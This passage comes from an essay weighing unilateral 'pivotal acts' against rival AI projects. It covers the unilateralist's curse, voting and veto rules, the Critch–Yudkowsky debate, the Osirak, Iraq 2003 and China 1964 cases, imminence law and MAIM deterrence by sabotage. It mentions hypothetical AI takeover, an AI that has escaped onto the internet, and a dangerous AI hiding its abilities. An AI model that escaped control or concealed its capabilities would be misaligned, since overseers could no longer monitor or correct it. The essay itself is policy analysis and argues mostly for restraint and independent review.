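A defender of the attack can reply that the same argument applies to building dangerous AI, since any one of several projects can do it and the most optimistic will decide for everyone. This is a good reason for collective control over AI projects. But it doesn't make the most alarmed project a good choice to impose that control, because that project too would be acting on the most extreme estimate in the group.

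### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. But people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing can also be dangerous, since a company that revealed why it expected a hard takeoff might teach its rivals how to cause one.

An actor can also correct its own estimate. Its decision matters only if nobody else would act, so it should estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else who could do it thinks it is a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values of possible acts average zero and vary about as much as the actors' errors. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

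With four actors and a true value of −1, the stricter rule cuts the chance of a mistaken act from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the rule only lowers the chance that somebody acts from almost 100% to 94%, since any of the four can still do it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse affects all agents, rational or not. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideal reasoners could avoid the curse without communicating, but they doubt that people can do the calculation in practice.

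Their last remedy is for the group to follow a rule for deciding what to do, even if its members still disagree about who is right. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards acting, though it wouldn't protect against that person's mistakes. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

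Suppose five actors each have a 16% chance of wrongly favouring an attack. If any of them can act alone, the chance of a mistaken attack is 58%. If at least three must agree, it is 3%. This improvement depends on their errors being independent. If all five rely on the same measurement, and it misleads them 16% of the time, the chance of a mistaken attack is 16% even when three must agree.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people may be unable to carry out an act because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among the leading AI companies would leave out everyone who avoided the technology because they considered it too dangerous, as well as the billions of people the attack would affect. Following national law doesn't solve this either, since the most confident government could then act for the whole world.

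The leak of the Pentagon Papers is a historical argument against all this deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked this secret history of the Vietnam War although most people with access to it presumably thought that would do no good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally and remarks that people often mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse did some good by offsetting that hostility.

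Ellsberg gave the public evidence and let other people decide what to do about it. A company that believed in a hard takeoff could do the same by publishing its evidence. If it attacked AI projects instead, it would be making the decision for everyone, so Ellsberg's case is a poor model for such an attack.

### When one veto is enough

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an act. If ten parties must all approve a necessary act and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise veto its resolutions.

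A treaty that requires unanimous consent before its members act against a secret data centre could therefore fail when it was most needed, especially if the data centre belonged to one of them. A majority rule protects against both approving a bad act and blocking a good one. If five voters are each wrong 16% of the time, the majority is wrong only 3% of the time. However, five governments take longer to decide than one.

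### What a plan does before anyone carries it out

Andrew Critch argues that merely intending a pivotal act makes the world more dangerous. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies would learn that one laboratory planned to destroy their hardware. Those companies would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would hurry to build AGI first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to attack outsiders for the greater good, and its managers would have to worry that one of those people might turn on them. Once the laboratory had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use the AI before competitors could defend themselves.

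A simple model of two companies shows how such a plan could cause a race. Suppose each company that races has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, which both value at −100. If only one company ends up with a safe AI, that company gains 30 and the other gains nothing. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each expects to gain 15. The table shows one company's expected result.

| The company's choice | The rival doesn't race | The rival races, and the winner will shut down the loser | The rival races, and both will finish |
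|---|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Race | −2.5 | −14 | −35 |

Neither company wants to race if its rival stays out. But if the winner will shut down the loser, a company that expects its rival to race should race too, because the losing project will be stopped before it adds to the danger. Two companies that each fear the other will race could therefore end up in a race that both would rather avoid. If both projects would instead finish, joining the race would nearly double the risk of catastrophe, so each company would do better to stay out whatever its rival did.

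The same model also shows why someone might want the plan. If both companies are certain to race, shutting down the loser reduces the risk of catastrophe from 44% to 25%. But the plan may also start races, which could add more risk than it removes. A commenter on Critch's argument thinks this effect hardly matters, because companies already have ample reason to race. That may be true of the leading companies today, but a credible threat of attack could also bring in governments that had stayed out of the race.

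Critch accepts that humanity should develop the ability to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. He objects to AI companies planning to develop and use it themselves. People accept that a fire brigade may break down a door to put out a fire, but they would be alarmed if a shopkeeper planned to break into competing shops because he thought they were a fire risk.

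Yudkowsky replied that such an international capacity was obviously impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, since that should be vastly simpler. Another commenter had made the same comparison, but conceded a year later that the world had moved at least slightly closer to governments stopping AI research. The commenter's estimate, also a guess, was still that one actor was far more likely to succeed alone than many acting together, even allowing for how others would react.

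Rob Bensinger worries about people treating pivotal acts as a shameful subject. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need one. If nobody can discuss them without sounding like a villain, then in that 10% of cases the people responsible will make their plan at the last minute, without decades of criticism to improve it. He would rather researchers openly compare specific plans and assign probabilities to them. He also thinks many people who disagree with Critch already keep quiet.

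These positions are more compatible than they seem, because people can stigmatise preparations for a pivotal act without stigmatising the discussion Bensinger wants. A researcher who publishes an analysis of pivotal acts opens it to criticism and doesn't threaten anyone's data centre. A company that hires staff and builds systems to carry one out does threaten its competitors, whatever it says in public. Stigma against such preparations would prevent much of the harm Critch describes.

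### Osirak, 1981

Governments have faced similar decisions about other countries' weapons. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear bombs. Israel also had a deadline, because the reactor was about to start running and an attack after that might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

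Israel only partly checked its belief. The cabinet debated the attack for months, and some senior intelligence officials had doubts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited in January and found no sign that Iraq was diverting nuclear material, though Israel distrusted their methods. French technicians were due to stay at the site for years, which would have made secret plutonium production harder. Israel was probably right that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb, but the danger was less immediate than the deadline suggested.

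People still dispute whether the attack helped, and nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Iraq responded with a secret and much larger programme to enrich uranium, which needed no reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons programme before 1981 and that the attack made its leaders determined to pursue one. Defenders of the attack reply that enrichment was slow and difficult, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

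After the attack, Iraq moved its nuclear work out of sight. Foreign inspectors had been able to visit the reactor, but outsiders learned the true size of the enrichment programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. An AI company whose chips had been destroyed might likewise rebuild in secret, and the attacker would then know less about its rival than before.

### Iraq, 2003

After that surprise in 1991, American intelligence agencies were determined not to underestimate Iraq again, which contributed to the opposite mistake a decade later. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

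They had written the assessment in about three weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the nuclear claim. Department of Energy specialists thought that some aluminium tubes others took for uranium centrifuge parts were probably for rockets. Much of the case for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was questioning and whom the Americans had hardly met.

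United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

After a search by more than a thousand people, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2005, a presidential commission found that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. By then the invasion had started a conflict that would kill more than 100,000 civilians.

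The failure happened partly because analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Suppose they had started 80% confident that Iraq had the weapons, and that inspectors would have had a 50% chance of finding them within four months. Four months of finding nothing should have reduced their confidence to 67%, and four more to 50%. If no result could have lowered their confidence, the inspections could not test whether Iraq had the weapons. An actor that expects a dangerous AI to hide its abilities could easily make the same mistake.

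Another cause was that several reports traced back to the same few sources, so the evidence looked more independent than it was. The agencies might have noticed this if someone outside their process had asked where each claim came from. The dissenting officials had done some of this checking, but their objections had little influence on leaders who already favoured war.

### China, 1964

The United States made a better decision about China. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy and some of his advisers feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia and behave recklessly. Mao Zedong had said that China could survive a nuclear war. American officials considered bombing or sabotaging Chinese nuclear sites, and in July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wasn't interested in joint action.

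Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined the case in detail in 1963 and 1964. He asked what China could do with a few bombs against a country that had thousands, and concluded that they would change the balance of power much less than people feared. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the important sites were, and thought an attack would gain a few years at best. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

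American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but fallout from the test showed that China had used enriched uranium. An attack based on that belief might have concentrated on the wrong plants. China never used a nuclear weapon in war, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Restraint also had some bad effects, since China's arsenal encouraged India to develop its own and China later helped Pakistan's nuclear programme.

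One good outcome can't show that restraint is always right, and China might have become more aggressive than Robert Johnson predicted. But Johnson asked the right questions. Everyone expected China to build a bomb, just as everyone in 2030 might agree that a rival company is about to build a superintelligence. Johnson also asked what would follow from a Chinese bomb and how long an attack would delay it. Those questions match the premises about how bad the danger is and whether the act's effects would last, and people can investigate them before they know exactly when the technology will arrive.

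If the United States had misjudged China, it could still have deterred China after the test, but nobody could deter a rival's first superintelligence if it immediately took over the world. Someone who expects a hard takeoff can therefore agree that the United States was right not to attack China's nuclear programme and still favour attacking an AI project. The attacker would then need good evidence that the superintelligence would take over immediately, because that is what makes AI different from a bomb.

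### When is a danger imminent?

International law also has a traditional test for when a state may strike first in self-defence, and lawyers still use it. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In the dispute that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate.

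None of the cases above clearly meets this standard. Iraq had no bomb when Israel attacked the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel had months to deliberate. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2002 the US government argued that the concept of imminence had to change because terrorists and hostile states could strike without visible preparations. The 2003 invasion of Iraq then showed how easily a looser standard could support a war against a threat that didn't exist.

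The *Caroline* test works poorly for a hard takeoff because the danger may become imminent only when it is too late to stop. Suppose a project will go from human-level AI to an unstoppable superintelligence in three weeks. A month before the superintelligence exists, the threat is speculative and there is still time to negotiate, so the test forbids an attack. Three weeks later, the threat may be imminent, but an attack might no longer work. The test also assumes that somebody intends an armed attack, but a careless AI company may intend only to sell software.

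One response is to ask whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed similar principles for self-defence against terrorists and other non-state groups. They take account of the probability and scale of an attack, and of whether there will be other opportunities to prevent it with less damage. This test fits a hard takeoff better than Webster's wording does. But every actor that expects a hard takeoff will think its last chance is close, and any evidence that it is mistaken may not arrive until afterwards.

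Webster's requirement of "no choice of means" still works better after the change. Even if an actor can't wait until the danger is certain, it can show that it asked for inspections, offered its evidence and proposed a mutual halt. A group that went straight to sabotage would fail this requirement however fast takeoff was.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states manage these threats through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tries to gain sole control through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this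 position.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A nuclear power retaliates after its rival has visibly attacked, but under MAIM a state has to sabotage its rival's project before the dangerous AI exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* calls this a critical vulnerability, because the United States and China would have to recognise when to intervene. They could act too late to stop the rival from taking control, or so early that they attack an ordinary research project.

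Past surprises suggest that detecting another country's progress in AI would be difficult. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the American shock at the efficient models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It adds that a secret nuclear explosion was much easier to detect than progress in AI. Even after METR's assessment from inside Anthropic, it was debatable whether progress there had doubled in speed, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably have much less evidence.

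Even good monitoring would produce false alarms over time. Suppose a state checks five foreign projects every three months, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly indicating that a project has crossed the threshold. Over five years it makes 100 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. If the state waits for two alarms in a row about the same project, and the errors are independent, the chance falls to about 4%. But the second check adds a three-month delay, and a hard takeoff might be over by then.

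Defenders of MAIM reply partly by making the line more specific. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* identifies the main danger as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all AI research by itself, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect states to learn much through espionage, and suggest inspections in which AI systems check a project without revealing its secrets. A line at full automation is clearer than one at "superintelligence", but it would still be hard for outsiders to tell when a project had crossed it, since a company could keep a few employees to approve decisions that its AI had effectively made.

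Their other reply is that states won't stay calm even if nobody proposes deterrence. A government would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as a threat to its existence, and American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. This is plausible, but it mainly shows that states will be tempted to sabotage each other. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts this but denies that the result would be stable. It argues that states can't monitor the red lines well, may doubt that sabotage would stop progress, and would be making decisions with enormous stakes and little certainty.

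Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. *Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic to deterrence, arguing that two states that deter each other would both slow down instead of racing. But it says deterrence would probably delay AI, not permanently halt it. It also warns that if projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could only threaten to bomb them, which would be dangerously unstable.

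Announcing the threat in advance gives MAIM one advantage over a secret pivotal act, because the target can avoid sabotage by staying below the line. This works only if both sides understand where the line is and the target can prove it hasn't crossed it. A state that can't prove this has little reason to hold back, since its rivals may attack anyway. Inspections would therefore give the target a reason to comply, as well as warning the attacker.

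### Checks available beforehand

An actor that writes down in advance what would change its mind should publish those criteria. If the American government had announced in 2002 how many months of fruitless inspections would change its mind, it would have found the inspectors' reports harder to dismiss. Published criteria also let other people point out that a test would come out positive even in ordinary circumstances. Rivals might learn to stay just below a published threshold, but the actor wants them to do that if the threshold is well chosen.

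The actor can also pay people to prove it wrong. In an earlier example, five of every six projects that felt sure they should attack were mistaken. Suppose reviewers reject 80% of mistaken plans and 10% of sound ones, and that review teams make independent errors.

| Independent reviews a plan must pass | Share of the surviving plans that are right | Share of sound plans lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% |
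| 1 | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |

Three reviews would raise the success rate to about the level the actor needed when it had a milder option and a mistaken attack could cause a catastrophe. But more than a quarter of the sound plans would fail review, which is the veto problem again. Real reviewers would also share some errors, so the success rate would rise less.

The choice of reviewers matters as much as their number. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. Most of the panel already believed that the agency was too complacent, and several of their alarming conclusions turned out to be exaggerated. A company considering an attack would need some reviewers who doubt that a hard takeoff will happen and others who expect one but would prefer a treaty to an attack. None of them should stand to gain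 power or money from the attack.

Reviewers can do little without the evidence, but companies have good reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's findings. A possible compromise is to let a few outsiders see all the evidence and publish their conclusions, along with a list of what they could not disclose. Some of these outsiders should come from countries the attack would affect. People in China, for example, would have little reason to trust an all-American panel that approved destroying Chinese data centres.

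These arrangements would have to exist before takeoff began. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, which is longer than some feared takeoffs would last. Reviewers who already worked inside the company, knew its systems and had a right to see new results could respond in days. If the company waited for an emergency to invite them, it would probably decide there was no time.

The target should have a chance to answer too, since it knows most about its own project, but its word alone may not be enough. In December 2002 Iraq truthfully declared that it had no banned weapons, but it had lied before, and few governments believed it. The inspectors who could enter Iraq's buildings and test its equipment were a much better source, and they were still working when the United States told them to leave.
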